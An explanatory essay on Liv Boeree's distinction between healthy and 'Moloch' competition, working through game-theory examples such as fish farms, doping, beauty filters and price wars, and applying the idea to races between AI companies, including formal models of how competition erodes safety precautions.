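# Liv Boeree's distinction between healthy competition and "Moloch" competition

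## Where Boeree's distinction comes from

Liv Boeree calls competition healthy when what benefits the individual player also benefits the whole, and unhealthy when it harms the whole, usually because each rival gives up something they all value in order to win. She calls the pull towards unhealthy competition "Moloch", after a god to whom, in legend, people sacrificed their children. The name personifies incentives that nobody controls.

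Boeree is a British science communicator who studied physics with astrophysics at the University of Manchester. She graduated in 2005 with student debt and, as she told the cardiologist Eric Topol in *Liv Boeree*, applied to television game shows to make money. She learned poker on one of them. She won a European Poker Tour title in 2010 and a World Series of Poker bracelet in 2017, and left the professional game in 2019. She now makes films and hosts a podcast, mostly about competition and the risks of new technology.

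### From the legend to Alexander's essay

Boeree told her version of the Moloch legend to the podcaster Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023). In it, a cult wants military power so badly that its members give up their children to a demon to get it. She takes the story as a warning against sacrificing too much of what one cares about for a narrow goal. She got the modern use of the name from the blogger Scott Alexander, who got it from the poet Allen Ginsberg.

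In Ginsberg's 1955 poem *Howl*, Moloch is something like the modern city, with money for blood and armies for fingers. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traces the figure further back, to Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis*. In *Meditations on Moloch*, posted on his blog Slate Star Codex on 30 July 2014, Alexander (2014) reads the poem as an answer to the question of who keeps things the way they are if everyone hates them. Many commentators take Moloch to mean capitalism, which Alexander thinks is a big part of it but doesn't quite fit. He adds that, although nobody believes a Carthaginian demon causes everything, talking as if one did is useful because it "throws into relief the degree to which the system isn't an agent".

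His first example is a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against one or fails to enforce one. If people expect each other to obey, they all obey, even though every citizen hates the rules and no ruler benefits from them.

Alexander admits that this is contrived and goes on to fourteen more realistic examples. Rats on a crowded island stop making art because the rats that spend all their time on food outbreed them. A factory owner who would like to pay better wages can't, since a cheaper rival would take the business. Countries buy missiles because their neighbours do, and the missiles sit unused in silos. Alexander generalises that in a competition to maximise X, competitors get a chance to "throw some other value under the bus for improved X". Those who take the chance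 prosper, and those who refuse die out or copy them. In the end the rivals are in about the same relative positions as before, but the value is gone. Alexander calls this a multipolar trap, "multipolar" because it has many competitors and no one over them. He also calls it a race to the bottom.

### The arithmetic of the fish farms

One of the fourteen examples uses numbers, and Boeree retells it. Alexander first wrote it around 2012 for a critique of libertarianism, which he republished on Slate Star Codex as *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017).

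A thousand identical fish farms share a lake, and each earns $1,000 a month before losses from pollution. Each farm's waste fouls the water and costs every farm, including itself, $1 a month. These losses total $1,000 per farm, so nobody makes any money. Then someone invents a filter that removes a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. If all the farms install it, each earns $700 a month.

Now take any one farmer, and let *k* be the number of other farms running without a filter. With a filter the farmer earns 1,000 − *k* − 300, or 700 − *k*. Without one, the farmer saves the $300 but suffers a dollar's worth of the farm's own waste, and so earns 999 − *k*. The difference is $299 whatever *k* is. (Alexander's farmers disconnect for "$300 extra profit", which forgets the dollar.)

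| Other farms without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | $999 |
| 300 | $400 | $699 |
| 600 | $100 | $399 |
| 999 | −$299 | $0 |

In every row, the farmer does better without the filter, but everyone's earnings fall from $700 at the top left to nothing at the bottom right.

The damage one farm's waste does to the other farms is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person whose action causes it. Alexander explains the term with a man who sells his house to a careless wasp farmer. Buyer and seller are both happy with the deal, but the neighbours, whom nobody consulted, get stung. On the lake, one farm's waste does $1,000 of damage a month, of which the owner bears $1 and the other farms bear $999. A $300 filter therefore benefits the farms as a group but loses money for the owner who pays for it. The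 farms' combined profits come to $700 for every farm that filters, so each filter that is switched off makes its owner $299 richer and reduces the combined profits by $700.

Game theorists call this structure the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual story, the police press two prisoners to inform on each other. Each gets a better deal by informing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither informed than if both did. Informing, like switching off the filter, is called defecting, which means making the choice that benefits oneself but harms the others. Boeree told Clearer Thinking that the two-person dilemma, played once, is the simplest form of Moloch, and that the usual form has many players.

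The lake without filters is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. A farmer who installs a filter when nobody else has one goes from earning nothing to losing $299. The lake with every filter running is not an equilibrium, because any farmer can go from earning $700 to $999 by disconnecting their filter. This makes the farmers' problem harder than the one in the country of electric shocks, where nobody would have a reason to start again if everybody stopped on the same day. Farmers who agree to use filters still have a reason to break the agreement. In Alexander's story, the farmers sign a pact after four hundred of them have disconnected their filters and even those without filters earn only $600. One man stays out and earns $999 while the rest earn $699, and the others gradually start disconnecting again.

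As evidence that real people behave like this, Alexander cites the cod fishery off Canada, where fishermen heard warnings of collapse but kept fishing because competitors would have caught whatever they left. He says there are many other cases, but he doesn't count them or look for fishermen who managed to agree among themselves. His arithmetic is sound for the lake he describes, but the essay has little evidence on how many real lakes are like it.

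Boeree gives another example of the same thing that doesn't involve money. Everyone at a stadium concert is sitting until a few people near the front stand up for a better view. The people behind them then have to stand too, and so on to the back of the stadium. Soon everyone is standing with aching legs, nobody sees any better than before, and it is too loud for them to agree to sit down.

### How Boeree took the idea up

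Boeree told Greenberg that Alexander's essay inspired her to start making videos about the problem. By November 2022 she was recommending it to her Twitter followers as long but worth it. Her film *The Beauty Wars* applies the idea to the filters people use to retouch their faces on social media. On 16 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, released an interview with her, *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI* (2023). One segment is titled "Moloch and WinWin", so she had a counterpart to Moloch by then.

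The counterpart soon became the name of a podcast about competition, Win-Win, which had just launched when Greenberg's interview came out on 2 November 2023. The month before, Boeree had spoken at a TED conference on artificial intelligence, where she met Topol. TED released her talk, *The Dark Side of Competition in AI* (2023), on 9 November. Boeree shared it in a post called *TED talk on Moloch and AI* on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, and asked them for criticism and help spreading it. She has also recorded a long conversation, *Misalignment, AI & Moloch*, with Daniel Schmachtenberger, who writes and speaks about threats to civilisation. She recommends it in Hear This Idea's *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*, the interview where she explains her vocabulary most fully. There she calls the multipolar trap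 a "Moloch trap" and openly says she rebranded it.

### What she changed

The relabelling is the smallest of Boeree's changes. Alexander writes about optimisation in general, meaning any process that selects strongly for one thing and erodes everything else. His examples include cancer cells, as well as religions and rumours that spread because they are catchy. He lists four things that have so far kept the process in check: spare resources, physical limits, firms' need to please customers and politicians' need to please voters, and coordination. He argues that technology will weaken the first three faster than it strengthens the fourth. By the end, he hopes for a superintelligent machine, on humanity's side, that could permanently end such competition.

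Boeree defines Moloch around many agents competing for something. When Greenberg asked her whether it could be at work in a state with only one party, she answered that some people would say so, since a dictatorship may be what is left when the most ruthless competitor has won, but that she prefers her definition for simplicity. It is easier to explain and apply, but it leaves some cases out. In Alexander's country of electric shocks, nobody is trying to win anything, so her definition hardly covers it, although he considers it a trap.

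She also gives healthy competition a larger place than Alexander does in the essay. Alexander grants that competition can serve people. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to please both the Americans who drink its coffee and the Ethiopians who pick it, and he counts such arrangements among civilisation's greatest advances, but he thinks they are fragile. The owner would no longer have a reason to look after the customers if a pesticide raised yields but sickened them without their knowing, or to look after the pickers if a robot could replace them. Boeree considers competition neutral in itself, with results that depend on the incentives within it, and thinks it generally drives progress.

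Boeree calls competition "healthy" or "unhealthy" rather than using game theory's terms "positive-sum" and "negative-sum", which cover only what the players win and lose. She wants to count the effects on everybody else too. Chess, for example, is zero-sum on the board, but the players may learn something or become friends, which in her view leaves the world slightly better off. Her terms let her say this without provoking, as she puts it, "angry game theorists".

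Boeree also adds to Alexander's account the mindset of the people who start a race. On Alexander's lake nobody has to be unusually selfish, because the $299 is reason enough. He says of business that "no one else has any choice in the matter". Boeree agrees that a trap needs no sadism, and that the Cold War powers could not act freely because each faced a real threat from the other. But she thinks traps differ in strength, and that it often takes a few people self-interested enough to make the first bad move before everyone else feels forced to follow. She seems to have drawn this partly from her own past. She told Topol that in her early twenties she brought an almost psychopathic will to win to the poker table. That did little harm in a game with clear limits that everyone had chosen to play, but she does not want it in people building powerful AI. She adds that perfectly enlightened leaders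 would still face the same dilemma. If she is right about the first move, changing how people think is part of the remedy. The payoffs on the lake give no reason to expect that, unless the farmers come to care about something besides profit.

Boeree uses the name of a demon rather than "coordination problem" because, as she said on Hear This Idea, "humans remember things through stories", and stories have good guys and bad guys. She wants to give a "blind, dumb collection of economic forces" a character that people can picture, though she doesn't think Moloch is real or has any agency. The name also covers several problems that usually have separate names, including arms races, social dilemmas and the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a resource they share. She told Greenberg that it helps to have an enemy to point at, like the last boss in a video game, and he agreed that an enemy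 can rally people in a way an abstract problem can't. Neither of them cited research for this, but it is plausible, and her own interest in the subject began with an essay about Moloch.

Alexander and Boeree use the figure for different purposes, however. Alexander personifies the system so that readers will notice that there is no person behind it. Boeree wants an opponent that people will remember and organise against, but personifying the system encourages them to look for a culprit. When her interviewer at Hear This Idea raised this difficulty, describing Moloch as a kind of anti-villain with no head to cut off, she agreed.

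## How to tell healthy competition from unhealthy competition

Boeree told Spencer Greenberg on Clearer Thinking that the difference between healthy and unhealthy competition is alignment, meaning whether the players' incentives lead them towards what is good for the whole. Her example was social media. Companies that compete to build the most addictive platform are in an unhealthy competition. The same companies could compete just as fiercely in a healthy one if the rewards went to whichever was best at teaching people about complicated subjects and getting them to talk to each other pleasantly.

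### The test as arithmetic

Boeree gives the test in words, but it can also be expressed in numbers. Suppose a move has an effect *a* on the player who makes it and *b* on everyone else, with gains positive and losses negative. The player has a reason to make the move if *a* is above zero, and the whole is better off if *a* + *b* is above zero. Incentives are aligned when *a* and *a* + *b* have the same sign.

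In the lake example from Alexander's essay, a fish farmer who switches off a filter gains $299 and costs the other 999 farms $1 each. So *a* is +299, *b* is −999 and the total is −700. The competition is unhealthy because the farmer gains while the farms as a group lose. Switching the filter back on reverses the sign of all three numbers, so the farmer loses money by helping the others.

By this test, a move can hurt people and still be healthy. A company that brings out a better product hurts its rivals by taking their customers. *b* includes both the rivals' losses and the customers' gains, and only the total matters.

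Judging a single move by itself can mislead, though, when the harm it does depends on how many others do the same. On the lake, each farm's waste does the same damage however many other farms pollute, so the effect of one filter is enough to judge by. Advertising in the night sky is different. Boeree told Hear This Idea about seeing drones form a Candy Crush advertisement over a city. She wouldn't mind a single display like that, as art or to make a point, but she thinks companies will fill the night sky if they are free to buy space in it. The first advertisement may do almost no harm and the hundredth a lot, so one has to compare a world where everybody advertises this way with a world where nobody does. Boeree judges bets between friends in a similar way, by considering whether it would be good if the whole world copied them.

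### Why "healthy" and not "positive-sum"

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the others lose. Boeree's point about chess, that both players can benefit from a zero-sum game, applies to most contests with a fixed prize. She told Greenberg that twelve years of poker had convinced her that no real game is zero-sum, because every game has some effect beyond what the players win and lose. It can be hard to tell whether that effect is good or bad. She said that learning poker was the worst thing that could have happened to some people. She goes back and forth on whether the world is better off with poker, but thinks it is. In 2022 she told the podcaster Lex Fridman that she would like to keep some zero-sum competition but ring-fence it so that its effects on everyone else stay controlled and positive.

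Her interviewer at Hear This Idea suggested what may be a better reason to say "healthy" rather than "positive-sum". In some games the players could create a lot of value by working together, but in the only equilibrium somebody defects early on. The fish farms, for example, could together make $700,000 a month but end up with nothing. It would be odd to call competition on the lake healthy because of money the farmers could have made. "Positive-sum", used this way, describes what the players could gain, while "healthy" describes where their incentives lead them.

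Boeree's favourite example of healthy competition is the Olympics. The number of medals is fixed, so athletes can only win them at each other's expense, but people in every country enjoy watching the Games together, though she grants that not everybody likes them. She also mentions the rival teams at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which raced to be the first to prove that the Higgs boson exists and then checked each other's results. Credit for being first is also a fixed prize, but the rivalry gave physicists more reason to trust the result, since few people look for mistakes as eagerly as a competitor does. Her business example is a company that makes money by building the best product for some problem. In her TED talk, she cited carmakers competing on safety and manufacturers competing to make solar panels more efficient.

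In all these cases, competitors win by producing something that outsiders want, such as an exciting race, a correct result or a safer car. The competition stays healthy only as long as there is no easier way to win.

### Doping and the conditions that turn a contest bad

Greenberg pointed out that Olympic athletes have an easier way to win, which is to take drugs. Nearly everyone would be better off if all the athletes agreed not to, but someone has to enforce the agreement. Boeree thought this was a very good example. She said that with so many people competing for such a prestigious prize, cheating is "almost an inevitability".

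Clean and doped Games can have the same athletes, events and medals, but they differ in whether doping is worthwhile. Suppose that *g* is the value to an athlete of the better chances a drug gives, *c* is the money and health lost by taking it, *p* is the probability of being caught, and *P* is the size of the penalty. Doping is worthwhile if *g* is greater than *c* + *pP*. Greenberg imagined two worlds without doping scandals. In one, the testers are so good and the penalties so heavy that cheating is irrational, so *pP* is large. In the other, the drugs are too expensive or dangerous to be worth taking, so *c* is large. In either world, even ruthless athletes would have to win by training.

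Boeree told Greenberg that a contest is more likely to turn bad when prizes are large, penalties are small, information is poor, there are many competitors, or there is no governing body. Large prizes raise *g*, and small penalties lower *P*. On Hear This Idea she added scarcity, which presumably works like a larger prize, because people who are short of something have more to lose by missing out.

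On information, Boeree argues that athletes who suspect the race is already unfair find it easier to talk themselves into cheating, and that this suspicion is hard to avoid in a large field. She imagines a runner with 30 opponents, each with only a 5% chance of being a cheat. If the opponents decide independently, the chance that all of them are clean is 0.95^30, or about 21%. The chance that at least one is cheating is therefore about 79%, compared with 5% for a single opponent.

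The calculation depends heavily on the runners deciding independently whether to dope. If all 30 ran for one team and the team's doctor decided for everybody, there would be a 5% chance that all of them were cheating and a 95% chance that none were. Real doping is probably somewhere in between, since some of it is organised, as in the Russian scandal that Boeree mentions. The average number of cheats in the field is one and a half in either case. That would move most runners down a place or two, but it could deprive the best clean runner of the gold, so suspicion ought to do the most damage where nearly all the reward goes to the winner.

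Suspicion also influences only some people. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating, whatever the others do, so a purely selfish runner has no reason to care about the 79%. The figure matters to runners who would rather race clean as long as the others do, but don't want to be the only honest person on the track. Boeree's remark about people talking themselves into it suggests she has such runners in mind.

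Agreement is also harder when many people are involved. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander describes a company with a million customers, each of whom pays it $100 a year and would have to pay $150 elsewhere. The company earns an extra $10 million a year by doing something that appals them all. A customer who leaves in protest is $50 worse off and costs the company $100, which it won't notice. The company has a reason to stop only if more than 100,000 customers leave, and no customer can count on that many others leaving. An overseer can help, but Boeree doesn't think that fully solves the problem. The Olympics have a governing body and national committees, and she says enforcement is still very hard with so many people involved.

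Boeree gave Fridman one more condition for unhealthy competition, a narrow measure of success. She considers a race to the bottom guaranteed when millions of people compete and a few numbers, such as likes and retweets, determine who wins. The blog Moontower Meta, which took up the subject partly through an interview with her, treats narrowness as the main cause. It argues that competition becomes unhealthy when it squeezes people's values into a narrow band, and that people give up the values they can't easily measure. That is plausible as a tendency, but "guaranteed" is too strong, because the efficiency of a solar panel is also a narrow measure and Boeree counts the competition over it as healthy.

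None of these conditions is part of the test. Companies racing to cure a disease may compete for an enormous prize, face many rivals and keep a lot of secrets, and the winner may still do the world a great deal of good.

### Beauty filters, step by step

Boeree's best-known example meets most of the conditions. She was trying to build a following on Instagram and noticed that her photos got more likes when she used a beauty filter. Likes bring followers, so anybody who wanted followers had a reason to use a filter.

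Boeree would upload a photo she loved, see the filtered version and no longer like the original. After a while she no longer liked her natural face. She also felt that she was misleading her followers, who were comparing themselves with an artificial picture and feeling worse. The other influencers she spoke to all agreed that the filters made them feel terrible, but far too many people were involved for them to stop together.

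As more influencers use filters, the advantage disappears, until all of them are left with the harm and no extra followers. Boeree says that just believing the others use filters is enough to push an influencer to use them too, as with the runner who suspects the other competitors. The platforms could act as overseers, but they have little reason to, since filtered pictures bring them more engagement and advertising revenue.

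Her evidence for the harm is mostly her own experience and those conversations, plus a guess that most women, if polled, would say filters don't make them feel better about themselves. In an October 2021 tweet that Moontower Meta reproduces, she wrote that in her experience the uproar over Instagram, Facebook and teenage depression was overlooking filters, "the bigger issue". She may be right, but showing it would take much more evidence than her own experience.

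*Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026) gives some theoretical support for the kind of trap Boeree describes. In its mathematical model, people on a social media site can post either what they really think or a more popular opinion. On heated topics, some of those who post the popular opinion end up worse off than if everyone had been honest. Each of them gains by switching, but when they all switch, their real opinion disappears from the site and they have to read more posts they disagree with. Each would prefer to enjoy the popularity while others who share their view keep defending it, much as each fish farmer would like everyone else to run a filter. The model is about opinions rather than faces, and it shows only that such a trap is possible, not how common it is. Strategic posting also affects people with different opinions differently, so not everyone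 in the trap loses.

Boeree says she eventually gained followers by making a point of refusing beauty filters, which complicates the filter case. For her, at least, refusing had a positive *a*. This is one of her reasons for thinking that traps differ in strength, since an influencer can bear the consequences of making a stand in a way the Cold War powers could not. The fish farmer is closer to the Cold War powers, because a farmer who keeps the filter running gives up $299 a month and gets nothing in return.

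Her experience probably makes the filter trap look weaker than it is for most people. She already had an audience, and she won followers by arguing against filters rather than by quietly posting unfiltered photos. A public refusal also attracts attention partly because it is unusual, so a million influencers probably could not all gain from making the same announcement.

### A price war, and who counts as the whole

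Beauty filters seem to hurt nearly everyone except the platforms. The test is harder to apply when a competition hurts one group and helps another, as a price war might.

Two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them $6 to make. At a price of $10 there are 100 buyers, split equally between the sellers, so each makes 50 sales at a profit of $4 and earns $200. At $9 there are 120 buyers. If only one seller cuts the price, that seller gets all 120 buyers and earns $360, while the other earns nothing. If both cut the price, they split the buyers again and earn $180 each.

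| | Both charge $10 | One cuts to $9 | Both charge $9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seller's profit | $200 | $360 | $180 |
| Second seller's profit | $200 | $0 | $180 |
| Sellers together | $400 | $360 | $360 |
| Saving for the original 100 buyers | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Sellers and original buyers together | $400 | $460 | $460 |

The sellers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Cutting the price raises a seller's profit from $200 to $360 if the other keeps its price, and from $0 to $180 if the other cuts too. So both cut, and each earns $20 less than before. If the whole is only the two sellers, this is unhealthy competition, and they should sign an agreement to keep the price at $10, like the fish farmers' pact.

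That agreement would hurt the buyers. When the price falls, the original hundred buyers save a dollar each, or $100 in total, while the sellers together lose $40. The twenty new buyers also gain, though less than a dollar each, because they weren't willing to pay $10. If the buyers count, the price war leaves the whole at least $60 better off, and the agreement is harmful. Many countries ban such agreements, so their lawmakers evidently count the buyers.

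The verdict can change again if making the extra twenty units puts waste into a river and costs the people downstream $100. With their loss included, the price war leaves the whole group $20 to $40 worse off. The sellers' incentives are the same throughout, and only the list of people whose gains and losses go into *b* has changed.

A prisoner's dilemma among the players is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to make a competition unhealthy. On Hear This Idea, Boeree mentions methamphetamine dealers, whose business is clearly misaligned with the good of humanity. If they all became better at selling the drug, they might all get richer and so not be in a prisoner's dilemma, but their competition would still be terrible for everyone around them.

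Boeree's descriptions don't quite settle whose gains and losses count. She told Topol that in a Moloch trap the players' choices make "everyone worse off than before", which fits the people standing at a concert but not the price war, since the buyers gain. On Hear This Idea she talked about whether a competition is "a net bad for the world", which allows some people to gain as long as others lose more. The second version fits her other examples better, and the arithmetic is based on it. It also counts people who have nothing to do with the game, possibly including those who aren't born yet. She argues that oil and phones are too cheap because their prices leave out how fast people are using up the materials, and that buyers today are borrowing from the future. A price war over phones could therefore look healthy to everyone alive today even if it harms people born later.

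Adding up dollars also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. Alexander's defence of trade unions on Slate Star Codex depends on rejecting a similar assumption. Workers who would all like to start half an hour later are in much the same position as the two sellers. Whoever asks first risks being fired, and whoever sides with the boss may get a promotion. If the workers agree to hold out for better conditions, their agreement is like the sellers' agreement on price, with the employer in the buyers' place. Alexander supports the workers' agreement because the stakes are unequal. A boss who loses one of a hundred employees is still 99% as productive, while the employee has lost everything they earn. If the two sellers were poor stallholders and their customers were rich, one might similarly decide that the sellers' $40 mattered more than the buyers' $100, but that would be a judgement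 about fairness or need, which the definition of healthy competition doesn't supply.

### Measuring the good of the whole

Boeree acknowledges that it is hard to measure whether a competition does good or harm. She told Greenberg that it takes moral philosophy to say what is good or bad, and wondered whether one would have to measure "universal utility" before and after the game. On Hear This Idea she said that judging side effects requires some way to quantify them, perhaps utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total well-being they produce. Her interviewer joked that this is "famously easy to do". In both interviews she said that most people can sense whether a competition is turning out well or badly.

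The difficulty is more awkward for Boeree than for most people, because adding *a* to *b* reduces them to one number, and she thinks a lot of competition goes wrong when people do that to everything they value. She told Greenberg that this is capitalism's "fatal flaw", and said on Hear This Idea that putting a dollar value on some things always loses information.

Her reply partly answers this, because the test depends only on the sign of the total, which is often obvious. If every fish farmer would be richer with all the filters running, nobody has to weigh one farmer's money against another's. If drugs leave athletes in about the same order as before but less healthy, it doesn't matter much how one measures health. Methamphetamine dealers do gain, but the damage is so much larger that any reasonable measure would give a negative total. Intuition is good enough in these cases, and insisting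 on a measurement first would only cause delay.

Intuition isn't enough to tell healthy competition from unhealthy competition when large gains and large losses fall on different people, or when the effects are hard to trace. Even social media, which Boeree treats as a clear case, is somewhat hard to judge, because many people enjoy it and learn from it as well as waste hours on it. When Greenberg asked her about harmful belief systems, she said that ideas compete too, but that she couldn't say whether their competition is aligned with the good of humanity. She isn't quite sure about poker either, even after playing it for twelve years. Intuitions also depend on where people stand. A seller who has lost a tenth of the month's profit and a customer who has saved a dollar will probably feel differently about the same price war, and asking more sellers or more customers won't settle the disagreement.

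## The distinction applied to artificial intelligence

In her 2023 TED talk, Boeree argued that the companies building artificial intelligence are caught in an unhealthy competition. They compete for computing power, money and talented staff, and the pressure to go fast leads them to cut back on safety testing. A chief executive may trust their own team to build a powerful system safely but fear that a less careful team will release one first, so the careful team speeds up. Investors who want quick returns add to this pressure, even at companies with benevolent missions.

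AI companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people can do. Boeree told Clearer Thinking that Google DeepMind was once alone in this race. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta then joined, and she thinks each new entrant gave the others more reason to move resources from safety to progress. *The Scouts* (2025), a podcast episode featuring Boeree and the philosopher William MacAskill, begins with a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico, where people worried about AI hoped its developers would cooperate. It then describes how competition between companies and countries largely ended that hope.

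In the talk, Boeree quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, without naming him. Nadella had said of Google, "I want people to know we made them dance." She told Topol that this reminded her of the cut-throat attitude she once brought to poker. Unlike her poker opponents, most of the people whom AGI would affect have no say in whether to take part. However, the remark is weak evidence of unhealthy competition. A company that puts pressure on a rival may only be forcing it to build a better search engine, which Boeree would call healthy. The competition becomes unhealthy if the rival gives up safety to keep up.

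### If alignment were easy

Boeree told Topol that if it were "trivially easy" to align powerful AI with the best of humanity and to minimise accidents, she would want more competition, because it would get everyone there sooner. Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue the goals people want it to. She thinks alignment is hard and that people could also misuse systems that work as intended, so competition takes everyone in the wrong direction faster.

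Her condition can be written as a comparison between benefit and expected harm. Suppose that going faster brings the world a benefit *B* from getting the technology sooner, but raises the chance of a disaster by *d*, and that the disaster would do harm *L*. Going faster is worthwhile if *B* is greater than *dL*. If alignment is trivially easy, *d* is close to zero and going faster is worthwhile. If alignment is hard, the answer depends on the sizes of *B*, *d* and *L*, so "not trivially easy" doesn't by itself make the race unhealthy. Someone who expects AI to cure many diseases will put *B* very high. Boeree puts more weight on *L*, which could include the lives of people who never agreed to the risk, and she therefore thinks developers should have to prove that their systems are safe.

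Boeree cited OpenAI's GPT-4 as her evidence that alignment is hard. The company tested it for six months, but by her account all kinds of unintended behaviour appeared within three days of its release, and thousands of users easily found ways round its restrictions. She hoped that Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, two prominent researchers who expect people to stay in control, would be right, but she hadn't heard a compelling argument from either. The GPT-4 case shows that a well-funded developer couldn't foresee how its product would behave. It also counts a little against the other half of her argument, since OpenAI was in a race and still spent half a year on testing.

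### How a race uses up safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled a very similar argument mathematically ten years before the talk. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

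A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Armstrong and his colleagues think this is close to the real situation, because researchers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. All the teams then choose the same *s*. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra chance of winning is worth the difference, *se*. The cost is that the team is now more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the cost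 balance when

*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, or *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If this is greater than 1, the teams take full precautions. Adding teams to the race doesn't change a team's chance of overtaking a rival by cutting a corner, but it makes the team less likely to win without cutting one, so the team has less to lose.

With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams take full precautions, so there is no risk. The chance of disaster rises to 33% with three teams, 50% with four and 60% with five. This supports Boeree's view that new entrants make the race more dangerous.

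The five-team race is also a Moloch trap in her sense. If every team took full precautions, each would have a 20% chance of building a successful AI. In equilibrium, each has only an 8% chance, because the winner's AI works 40% of the time. But if only one team switches to full precautions, its chance of winning falls from 20% to about 3%, while the chance of disaster falls only from 60% to 58%.

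These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that cutting safety helps a team win and that only the winner poses a danger. But it does show that teams can fall into the trap without being reckless, because every team in the model wants to avoid causing a disaster.

### What rivals know about each other

Boeree told Clearer Thinking that Moloch thrives on imperfect information. Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find almost the opposite in their model, where the teams are safest when they know least. The table gives the chance of disaster calculated from their formulas, again with *e* = 1.

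| What each team knows | 2 teams, *μ* = 2 | 5 teams, *μ* = 2 | 2 teams, *μ* = 10 | 5 teams, *μ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When *μ* is large, capability matters much more than risk-taking, so cutting corners gains little and the race is safer. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks to make up the difference if it is weak. When every team's capability is public, a leader far ahead of the second-place team can take full precautions, but one that is barely ahead has to cut safety to stay in front. Extra teams make close finishes more likely, but they can lower the risk when capability is private and *μ* is large, because the winner of a big field is unlikely to be one of the weak teams that take risks.

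The two claims conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different information. Boeree's runner doesn't know whether the others are cheating, and the teams in the model don't know how good the others are. Learning that rivals are clean makes it easier for a runner to stay clean, but learning that one is close behind makes it harder. Boeree seems to have seen this difficulty herself when, talking to Greenberg about nuclear weapons, she wondered whether near-perfect information about opponents would make the situation more or less volatile.

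*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* extends the model to races where a small lead improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. Rivals compete harder when they learn that they are close and relax when they learn that they are far apart. Making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when small leads are highly decisive. Otherwise the relaxing effect is larger, and openness makes the race safer.

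*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether rivals can see each other stop. In its model, two firms advance a technology, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built, and the danger ends once both have stopped. If its rival stood still, a firm would continue as long as the rate at which progress raised its profits exceeded the rate at which disaster might occur. Roughly, it would continue if another year's work raised profits by 10% and carried a 4% risk of disaster, but not if the risk were 12%.

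If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where those rates meet, because whoever stops there knows that the other will follow. Competition may still take them further than a monopolist would go. If they learn of a stop too slowly, both may race until disaster. When the risk is high enough that each firm would stop if the other did, firms that strongly suspect their rival will never stop always race to disaster. Faster detection can even do harm at intermediate levels of trust, because it tempts each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop.

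*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which a big enough advantage from coming first leads players to race, however large the shared catastrophe would be. If this holds for AI companies, making their leaders more afraid of catastrophe would do little unless somebody also reduced the advantage of coming first.

### Pledges, pauses and a race to the top

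In the TED talk, Boeree proposed that companies compete over who has the best security and does the most for alignment research. She thought regulation could help, but that the people inside the game have the most influence over it. She asked for leaders willing to "flip the Moloch's playbook".

When Boeree posted the talk on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who works on AI alignment and game theory approved of nearly everything else but called this part speculative. Leaders who tried it might get fired, so the commenter thought it was more important to consider what they would lose by refusing to race. The five-team example supports the commenter, since the careful team gives up most of its chance of winning. A race to the top needs customers, investors or governments to reward the safest company, so that safety raises its score.

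The companies' record since the talk is mixed. Boeree gave some of them credit for their promises, including OpenAI's pledge to put 20% of its computing power into alignment. Topol recalled her saying that these were just words, and added that nobody had yet seen them turned into action. OpenAI broke up the team responsible for this work in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month that the team had never received its 20%. Anthropic has several times revised its scaling policy, which ties its safeguards to how capable its models are, and companies can change such self-imposed rules when a rival gets ahead.

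Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. Their answers are close to what Boeree's theory predicts, though it is easy to say that one would stop if everybody else did.

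Outside auditors could make such promises more believable, which matters a great deal in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But an auditor who checks a company's internal controls doesn't necessarily tell its rivals whether the company has slowed down, which they would need to know before slowing down themselves.

### The case for racing

Some people accept that there is a race and conclude that their side should win it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this view and rejects it. The view's supporters want a government, most often that of the United States, to reach AGI first. They think it should therefore avoid rules that slow its own developers and try to slow its competitors. One of their main assumptions is that somebody else, usually China, is racing too or soon will be.

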